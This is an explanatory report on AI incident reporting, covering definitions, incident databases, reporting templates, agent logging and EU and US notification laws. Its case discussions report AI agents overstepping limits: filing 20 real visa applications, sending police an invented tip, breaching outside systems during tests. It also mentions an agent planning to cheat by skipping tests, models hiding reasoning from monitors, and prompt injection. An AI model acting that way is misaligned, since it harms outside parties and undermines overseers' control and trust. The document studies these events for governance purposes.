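# Reporting AI incidents, near-misses and partial safety results outside standard publication

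## What AI safety information does not fit a research paper

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system did harm, nearly did harm, or went beyond what its operators allowed, and passing the record to people who can use it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such reporting systems for decades. The practice is young in AI, and knowledge is scattered among the companies that build the models, the outside evaluators who test them, and the businesses and individuals who use them. Much of what these people know is hard to publish as research. For example, a developer may know that a model once did something forbidden but not know why, or an evaluator may have run out of money a third of the way through a planned test.

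### The terms

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the literature and found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is. One definition they collected restricts the word to worrying or otherwise notable test results, while another is broad enough to include events where AI brought a benefit. So it helps to define some terms first.

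An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, such as a coding assistant deleting a company's code. A *near-miss* is an event that could have become an incident, such as the assistant issuing the delete command but a permission check blocking it. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an incident, whether or not anything has happened yet, such as a test machine that has a live internet connection when everyone believes it is offline. A *flaw* is a reproducible weakness in a model or system, such as a chatbot misreading drug doses whenever the user writes them in micrograms. A *partial result* is an evaluation finding that is incomplete, inconclusive, negative or based on few runs, such as a test for deceptive behaviour that found none in ten attempts.

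Incidents and near-misses are events that happen at a particular time, while hazards and flaws are conditions that persist until someone fixes them. A partial result is evidence, often weak, about whether such a condition exists. This is one reason it doesn't fit easily into reporting schemes built around events.

### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim arrange most of this material in a sequence of four stages: hazard, situation, near-miss and harm event. Suppose a company builds an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and the agent tends to look for another route whenever a step fails. In a sealed laboratory, that tendency is only a hazard. When the company connects the agent to its live payment system, it exposes the hazard to the outside world and creates what Wei and Heim call a situation. If a payment fails and the agent tries to draw on a different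 account, but the bank's approval rule stops the transfer, the result is a near-miss. If the transfer had gone through, it would have been a harm event.

Wei and Heim group hazards and situations as "issues" or flaws, and near-misses and harm events as incidents, so their definition of "incident" is broader than many others. The division matters for reporting because different people see different stages. Some hazards are visible only to specialists, such as red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, while a customer sees a harm such as missing money. Wei and Heim therefore think that flaws may need separate reporting channels from incidents.

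Near-misses deserve attention in this framework mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm; another estimate has near-misses occurring up to 300 times as often as harm events. Those figures come from medicine, and Wei and Heim say only that AI near-misses would be similarly valuable if the proportions were similar, which nobody can yet check. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, mature high-risk industries track near-misses as part of their monitoring, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

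### Harm, or a broken limit

Two official definitions show how much depends on where the line falls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, ties the word "incident" to harm that has actually occurred. Its definition comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, who drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, for them, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

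- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

These categories are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss as harm to property, and deliberate misuse as use. Training a model can also qualify if it infringes copyright.

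The OECD uses "hazard" for cases where harm was only plausible, and Perset and Aranda expressly include near-misses. A year later, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept the OECD's definitions of "incident" and "hazard" and built a reporting format on them. "Hazard" therefore covers both an agent that a safeguard stopped at the last second and a poor design choice that has never caused a problem, so a count of hazards does not show how many were near-misses.

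On 16 October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI incident response, chiefly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance prefixes its terms with "SI", for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

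According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, a *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The policies can be implicit. The summary defines a *control near-miss* as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies arrived at the idea by contrast with cybersecurity, where a computer system is the target of an incident rather than, as here, the source.

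Neither federal definition requires harm. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. His example is a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident. Under the OECD's definition it is probably a hazard, unless the stray applications themselves count as a harm.

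In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. A register that accepts only incidents that caused harm could miss most of the rest.

The federal definition has its own gaps, and the largest comes from the word "uninstructed". In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read. The agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed by the attacker, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot because the affected companies need protection either way. His firm sells security services, but his argument is sound regardless. Hoefer defends the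 distinction on the grounds that being tricked and straying unprompted are different failures. That seems right if the aim is to learn whether agents stay within their limits, but it is a poor basis for counting victims.

Harm that a system does while working as intended is also missing. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million fraud in which general-purpose AI helped the criminals without any agent breaking an operator's rule. Read plainly, the two sets of definitions sort some typical cases as follows.

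| Case | OECD | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and harms nobody | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Control incident |
| A safeguard stops the agent just before it leaves | Hazard | Control near-miss |
| A criminal uses a generated video to steal money | Incident | Not covered |
| Instructions planted by an outsider make an agent leak customer records | Incident | Not a control incident |
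| An evaluation ends after a third of its runs with nothing found | Not covered | Not covered |

Laws in the European Union and California use even narrower definitions, most of them tied to severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that, under any definition, it is unclear whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or hundreds.

### Why papers suit this material badly

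Reviewers expect a research paper to make a claim that holds beyond the case at hand, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. A single event offers neither, and often the people who discovered it cannot repeat it. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists one problem raised there as the tendency of AI systems to sometimes give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Few venues would accept a paper reporting that something happened once and that nobody could make it happen again.

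Time is the next obstacle. Review at a large machine-learning conference usually takes some months, and a journal can take longer. AI researchers avoid part of this wait by posting preprints (papers released before review), so slow publishing is less of a problem here than in medicine. But they still have to finish the extra runs, comparison models and writing before they can post one. A second laboratory with the same misconfigured test machine needs to hear about the problem within the week, and a single paragraph would be enough to explain it.

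Publication also favours novelty. The fifth report of a known failure adds almost nothing to a researcher's publication record, but anyone estimating how often the failure occurs needs it as much as the first. Hoefer makes a similar point about close calls, which can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. The preference for novelty also works against negative results. If three teams look for a dangerous behaviour, find nothing and publish nothing, a fourth may spend its budget on the same search.

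Confidentiality may be the hardest of these problems, because better writing or faster review would not remove it. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need both technical context (how users interacted with the system, what an agent did, how its permissions changed) and organisational context (who approved the design, which safeguards were on record) to explain why an incident happened. The technical logs can contain users' private data, and removing names does not always protect those users. The organisational records can be riskier for the company. Hoefer notes that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A published paper gives every reader the same information, so it cannot provide the logs to a regulator, the lesson to other developers and only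 a summary to the public.

Many of the people who notice AI incidents are not researchers. A customer who files a bug report, for example, won't write a research paper about it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### The worry about quick reports

A reasonable objection to fast, unreviewed reports is that they will spread mistakes. The first explanation of an event is often wrong, and a striking wrong explanation spreads further than its correction. Errors can also enter incident statistics. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as Perset and colleagues describe it, gathers its cases from news outlets, so it may record a reporter's misunderstanding. Even simple counts are uncertain. The Mitiga executive who found roughly 30 disclosed cases says that, by his own tally, the true number is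 probably more than 80.

A headline saying that a model "showed no sign" of a behaviour can be accurate but badly misleading when the partial result behind it comes from only a few runs. Suppose an evaluator runs a test ten times and never sees the behaviour. If the runs are independent, a behaviour with a true rate of 26% would be absent from all ten about one time in twenty (0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05). Ten clean runs therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a behaviour that occurs in a quarter of all runs.

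The concern about mistakes in reports that skip peer review is strongest when a report asserts a cause or a rate, and much weaker when it states what happened, when, and what remains unknown. Peer review would not catch every mistake, since a referee without access to the logs cannot check the central facts. A quick report needs a visible label for how much it has been checked, and a way for its author to correct it.

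### Five formats

Five formats can carry information that papers leave out, each with a different drawback. A structured *incident record* describes one event in fixed fields, which people can update and compare across cases. It is usually public, and editors can check it against its sources, but it includes only the details that fit its fields. A *notification* is a legally required or voluntary report to a public authority. It can be fast and include information no company would publish, and the authority can ask questions, but the public may see little or none of it. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe cases, with a brief first notice soon after discovery and the findings later.

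A *confidential registry*, like those aviation has used since the 1970s, knows or can reach the people who report to it but hides their identities from everyone else, and releases only lessons or records without identifying details. People will admit more to such a body, but outsiders have to trust its summaries because they cannot trace them back to the event. A *rapid incident report* is a public account of a single event, issued within days or weeks and open to revision. It gets little outside checking at first, and a developer writing its own report decides what to leave out. A *research note* is a short public write-up of a preliminary or partial result, labelled as such. It takes longer to publish than an incident report and contains less than a paper, but it can describe enough of the method for another team to repeat the test.

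## What an incident record contains

Most AI incident records that outsiders can read are in a few public databases. These databases depend heavily on what the press or the companies have already made public, which limits what the records can contain.

### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and gathers the published reports about it under that number. Incident 1054, for example, has a title, a date in April 2025, a short summary and, in one listing, five reports. Researchers can cite the number to direct readers to the collected reports. Members of the public can submit reports, which editors check, and the database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

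The database's editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so they can list unproven cases and near-misses. The entries differ so much in scope that a count of them combines quite different things. Incident 1054 covers a whole report by Anthropic on misuse of its model Claude, with cases of influence operations, recruitment fraud, malware development and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. Another entry concerns a Russian disinformation network and an audit in which ten chatbots repeated its stories 33% of the time, which is a flaw in the chatbots rather than a single event. That entry's date, 24 February 2022, appears to mark when the network began work, not when any chatbot repeated a story.

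The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects news coverage and labels each case an incident or a hazard. A typical entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), gives a date, an AI-generated summary and the reason for its label, which is that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Stating the reason lets readers who disagree with the label see where they disagree. The OECD warns on the same page that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

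The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). It covers automated systems that many people would not call AI. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition requires an event to be sudden, to have become public, and to have caused harm or been capable of causing it. Read literally, this excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as years of biased credit scoring, and a near-miss inside a company until it becomes public.

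### What press coverage misses

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the logs of its cybersecurity evaluations. According to the passage the blogger Willison (2026) quotes, the company reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, the earliest in April. It published them on 30 July. For about three months journalists could not have reported these events, because the company itself had not noticed them.

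The people affected may not notice an incident either. On 18 July 2026 another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and a spam filter caught it before investigators saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to the dates in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police then published their own account. Most of the other organisations in the same batch of cases remain anonymous. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that they asked Anthropic not to name them, to protect their systems. A database that relies on news reports will therefore lack the names of these affected parties.

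News reports are also poor evidence about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that contributing to the existing databases is voluntary, and that the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Without that material, an outsider can often establish that an agent did something wrong but not why.

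### Four templates compared

A reporting template is meant to get the missing details from the people who have them. Four are worth comparing. The European Commission has published forms for the serious incidents that companies must report under the EU's AI Act. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed components for a mandatory scheme that would cover near-misses as well as incidents. The OECD's common framework, by Perset and colleagues, has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed these three and then wrote their own template.

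| | European Commission | CSET | OECD | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | EU database ID, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | System cards, model cards, datasheets | Usage context, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Model name and version, intended and actual use, autonomy, links to other tools |
| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause left to the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Direct or contributing cause; misuse, overreliance, human error; failures in data, model or system | Suspected factors, with "unknown" as an option |
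| Harm | Core types and severity | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can repair it | Core types and severity | Eight boxes, plus economic damage |
| Who is affected | Users | Affected entities and individuals | Wider groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses | Users and non-users, counted separately |

The differences come largely from disagreement about what a report is for. The Commission treats the system like an item in a product recall, where the authority must first work out which item failed. That makes sense for a medical device with AI inside it, but less so for a language model, because the developer can change the model behind the same product name and there is no batch number to look up. The OECD's fields give a better idea of how people were using the system, while an investigator could use the CSET components to go straight to the technical documents.

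Even dates can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission has fields for start, end and detection dates but does not define them. The end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and for somebody wrongly refused a benefit those could be months apart. Their own template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. This is clearer but hard to apply to a model that behaved badly without having a fault in the ordinary sense.

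Which people a record covers also matters. The Commission's focus on users would suit a case where a chatbot gives its user dangerous medical advice. But the Philadelphia police were not using Claude, so a field for users alone would have left them out.

### Reports in stages

The template by Sidhu and colleagues follows five principles, which deal mainly with the fact that reporters know little at first:

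- *Iterative*: the reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final. The body that receives the initial report assigns it an ID, and later reports carry the same ID.
- *Pragmatic*: the initial report needs only what a reporter can reasonably supply, such as the system, the type of harm, its approximate size and the suspected causes.
- *Epistemically transparent*: the reporter marks entries as known, estimated or unknown.
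- *Unambiguous*: precise questions come with explanations. A reporter chooses among possible factors, such as a data problem or a governance failure, and does not face a bare question about "likely causality".
- *Analysable*: software can read the report, so other people can add finer categories later.

Anthropic's disclosures from the summer of 2026 show why the link between stages matters. Anthropic described its account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) as its current understanding and promised to update it if details changed. The OECD monitor's entry, dated 1 September, attributes the events to misconfigured test environments. In a follow-up that month, Anthropic named two recurring problems in Claude's behaviour: it tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in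 the narrow pursuit of a task.

The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. The misconfiguration gave the model a route to real systems, and the model's behaviour explains why it used that route. A developer that sees just the early explanation may check only its network settings. If both explanations were filed under a common ID, the developer would find the later one alongside the earlier one.

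The weakness of staged reporting is that people may file the initial report and never follow up. A legal deadline can force a first report within days, before anyone understands the cause, and a database could fill with records that lack the most useful information. Sidhu and colleagues accept that open questions may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. Demanding a full causal analysis at the start would be a poor solution, though, because reporters would either guess or delay reporting.

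### What agents add

When a conventional AI system wrongly flags a transaction as fraud, one input and one output may be most of the story. An agent can take hundreds of steps, and the mistake that matters may come long before the harm. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident analysis in fields such as aviation and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- *system factors*, which are the same wherever people use the agent, such as its training data or the developer's standing instructions;
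- *contextual factors*, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page;
- *cognitive errors*, meaning failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

One event can involve all three kinds of factor. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page makes an agent send its user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and the business that deploys the agent can block the site. A record with space for only one cause would leave out the basis for one of these fixes.

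Ezell and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that usually looks up a buyer's order history, but sometimes hits its request limit and gives generic advice instead. From the conversation alone, this looks like a weak model, but the tool log would show that a request was refused. They therefore want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Some of this belongs in the report, while developers and deployers should keep the rest and provide it on request.

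The chain of thought can be especially useful. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But the researchers who studied that behaviour also found that penalising such thoughts during training can lead a model to hide what it is doing, so an investigator who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning cannot conclude that nothing was wrong.

A more detailed list comes from Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. They were concerned with attacks on agents, though they think the same description could serve for incidents that an agent causes by itself. Their list has 17 elements. Several come in pairs that separate the design from what actually happened:

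- the tools the agent could use, and the tools it did use, with the exact requests and responses;
- the autonomy its designers allowed, and the autonomy it had at the time;
- the planned arrangement of cooperating agents, and the agents that took part.

The pairs are valuable because an agent's formal permissions may reveal little about what happened in an event. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, it matters a great deal whether a person read and approved the code or the agent published it unattended. The list also covers what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, whose permissions it was using, and who delegated the task to it. Without those last two, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or its user had given it far too much.

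Logs can also record an agent's actions without showing what they meant, a problem Pustozerova and colleagues call the semantic gap. For example, a log may show a click on some part of a web page when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". In one of Anthropic's October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions during an evaluation to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. A list of clicks would not distinguish that error from deliberate disobedience.

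Logging costs money and may capture personal data or trade secrets. An attacker might even provoke an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an operator keeps from the part it discloses. Deleting logs early is also risky. EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months for the systems it covers, but their paper warns that an attacker who compromises a system gradually may go unnoticed for longer than that.

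For most agent incidents, a public database entry would be much better if it included just the model version, the instructions, the tools and permissions, the degree of human approval, and a reference to the preserved logs. Investigators with access could use the reference to find the logs, and the public record would stay readable.

### The visa applications as a record

The incomplete visa applications mentioned earlier are a good test of a template because the facts came from several sources. Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 does not name an agency, and it attributes the form to an unreleased research model, which may have closed the practice copy by accident. The total of 20 applications came from a State Department spokesman, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

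The record below uses the main fields from Sidhu and colleagues' template, with extra rows for the details needed when an agent is involved. The initial version relies on press summaries and quotations of Anthropic's account. The follow-up adds statements from the State Department and the White House.

| Field | Initial record | Follow-up record |
|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | Blank until the receiving body assigns one | The ID of the initial record |
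| Start date | Unknown | Estimated: August 2025 or May 2026 (sources conflict) |
| Detection date | Estimated: between July and 9 October 2026 | Estimated: late September 2026 |
| End date | Unknown | Unknown; Anthropic told the White House that the activity had ceased |
| What the system did | Submitted a real government form in place of a practice copy | Submitted 20 incomplete nonimmigrant visa applications on a State Department website |
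| Model and version | Unreleased research model; name and version unknown | Unchanged |
| Intended use | Other: filling in a practice form during an evaluation | Unchanged |
| Instructions | Exact wording unknown | Unknown |
| Tools and permissions | Access to the live web known; the rest unknown | Unchanged |
| Human approval before submission | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number of runs | Unknown | Unknown |
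| Affected party | A government body, name unknown | US State Department |
| Type of harm | Other: none established | Other: stray applications; none processed, no department system hacked |
| Economic damage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suspected factors | Practice copy unavailable; model continued when it could not do the task as given | Unchanged; root cause unknown |
| Action since | Live internet access cut off for all internal evaluations | Unchanged |

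Sources disagree on the start date, which shows a gap in the template. According to PJ Media, a State Department official said the model submitted 19 applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026. *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, in HuffPost's Greek edition, puts one application in May 2026 and the other 19 that August, and Hoefer also places both months in 2026. If the earlier date is right, about 13 months passed before Anthropic found the first 19 applications, and a developer that kept logs for only six months would have had only the May 2026 application left to examine. If the later date is right, the delay was between four and five months.

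"Estimated" is the wrong word here because the problem is that two accounts disagree, and the department's own records could presumably settle which is correct. If there were a fourth status, "disputed", the next editor would know what to check.

The two columns may not describe the same event. Anthropic did not say which agency received the form in its example, and the State Department released its figures separately. The match is very plausible, since both accounts involve an Anthropic test model and a live government form. Still, an editor should mark the connection as estimated and keep the two accounts distinguishable, so that somebody can separate them if the match proves wrong.

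The harm field also fits badly. Sidhu and colleagues provide boxes for physical, psychological, financial, environmental and reputational harm, discrimination, privacy violations and "other", but none for "none". A near-miss, or an agent that crossed a limit without hurting anyone, has to go under "other". Similarly, the list of intended uses includes facial recognition and medical diagnosis but has no entry for an agent that operates a web browser.

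### Free text and fixed categories

The poor fit of those categories is one argument for letting reporters write in their own words. The most useful fact in the visa case is that the practice copy was missing and the model carried on with the real form. Another developer could look for the same situation in its own tests. A record limited to the fixed categories would contain only "model issue", "deployment context" and "other", which could describe hundreds of unrelated events.

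People writing free text leave out things nobody asked about, and it is hard to compile counts from a thousand narratives. Pustozerova and colleagues also object that a narrative can reveal who was involved. They recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough to contain many cases each, since a rare combination of narrow categories can identify a company almost as surely as its name. That advice seems right for large sets of records that a regulator releases for statistics, but it would be a mistake to apply it to records that engineers are supposed to learn from.

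A narrative can also include opinions. The White House described Anthropic's October cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, while Anthropic described their real-world impact as minimal. Neither description says what the model did. Sidhu and colleagues' template sensibly has a free-text box for observable behaviour, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and a separate section for suspected causes. This way, the description can stay the same if the theory about the cause changes.

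Categories can also be provisional. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. One scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, marks each label "known" or "potential" so that analysts can exclude the doubtful ones. However, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Schemes also become outdated as technology changes. One based on the AI methods of ten years ago would put most current incidents under "other", but constantly revising it would make totals impossible to compare from year to year.

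The best incident record is probably a short factual narrative with a few stable categories, in a format that lets others add finer labels later. This means less work for the reporter, who may be a customer or a busy engineer, and leaves the difficult classification to someone who can see many cases together.

### Counting repeated events

Anthropic's July cases can reasonably be counted as one, three or six, depending on the unit. The company counted three incidents across six evaluation runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The OECD monitor has a single entry for all of them.

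Which count is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone interested in harm to outsiders would count the three organisations. Someone estimating how often the model behaves this way needs the six runs and the total of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, which give a rate of about one run in 23,500. That rate applies only to those evaluations. Many of the runs may have given the model no way to reach a real system, in which case the rate among runs that did would be higher.

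The 20 visa applications raise the same difficulty more sharply. If the model submitted 19 of them in one run because it was stuck in a loop, that would be one failure with 19 consequences, and a limit on repeated submissions might have contained it. If it submitted them in 19 separate runs, the evidence for a persistent tendency would be much stronger, and a limit within each run would not have prevented any of them.

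The template by Sidhu and colleagues has no field for the number of runs or attempts, but Dixon and Frase include frequency among their components. A workable rule would be to keep one record for each connected episode, with separate totals for runs in which the behaviour occurred, runs examined, actions taken and organisations affected. If the same failure later appeared in another product, it would get its own record with a link to the earlier one. An analyst could then count 20 stray applications as one incident or as 20, depending on the question.

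## Notifications to public authorities

Reporting to public incident databases is voluntary, but several laws now require companies to report the worst events to an authority, usually within days. Authorities, unlike database editors, can also demand answers. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish this formal notification from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Notification helps an authority contain harm or enforce the law, while information sharing helps everyone else learn. Most existing duties are designed to help the authority, and much of the debate about near-misses is over how far the law should also require sharing.

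The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the *provider*, the company that puts a high-risk AI system on the European market, to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. A business that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

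A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near-misses.

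The provider notifies the product safety regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

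The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is sensible for AI because a developer may first want to patch the model, which would destroy the evidence. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and it must inform the European Commission. The Act creates no public register of these reports, and officials must keep trade secrets in them confidential. The public could therefore hear about a recall without seeing the report that led to it.

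Article 73's reporting duty covers only systems classified as high-risk, so it will have almost nothing to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

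The duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Article 55 of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", a status the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

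Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Specific time limits are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act. The Code's time limits start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, whereas the time limits for high-risk systems start when it becomes aware of the incident itself.

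| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category matters most for agents. It includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

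These limits apply to the *initial report*. If the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an *intermediate report* with new information at least every four weeks. A *final report* is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This schedule makes it harder to skip the follow-up, but it works best when the incident has a clear end, such as the closing of a stolen account. A company may be unable to say when it resolved a model's tendency to ignore the limits of a task.

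Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but without these fixed deadlines. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. The public sees as little of these reports as it does of reports on high-risk systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, criticises the EU rules for not requiring independent investigation of incidents or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

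### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of *frontier models*, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
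- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The clause on deception is the only one that requires no actual harm. It exempts evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, because otherwise laboratories would have to report their own tests whenever they succeeded in doing so.

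The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. The Office reviews developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law does not require an independent investigation. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

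The reports are exempt from requests under the state's public-records law. From 2027 the Office must instead produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Few companies train models of this size, so the report may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous, and in a year with only one incident there would be nothing to aggregate.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, so a company subject to both laws would need to file in New York well before its California deadline.

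In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) of the Citizens and Technology Lab argue that the Act has the wrong focus. They think the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the risk from an agent, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The original developer often cannot see what happens to these models afterwards, so a duty on that developer alone will miss incidents. Matias and Zhang want the companies that build and deploy products on top of the models to report incidents too. This would produce many more reports, though from organisations with less technical knowledge of the model.

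### The federal guidance

The voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 is much broader. The last three of its ten practices deal with reporting. The account below follows the law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

Under Practice 8, an organisation whose agent compromised somebody else's systems should notify the owner, even if those systems were only a stepping stone to another target. It should give the owner's incident responders a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as the model's developer and the firm that ran the evaluation. None of the state or EU rules above entitles the affected company to comparable evidence.

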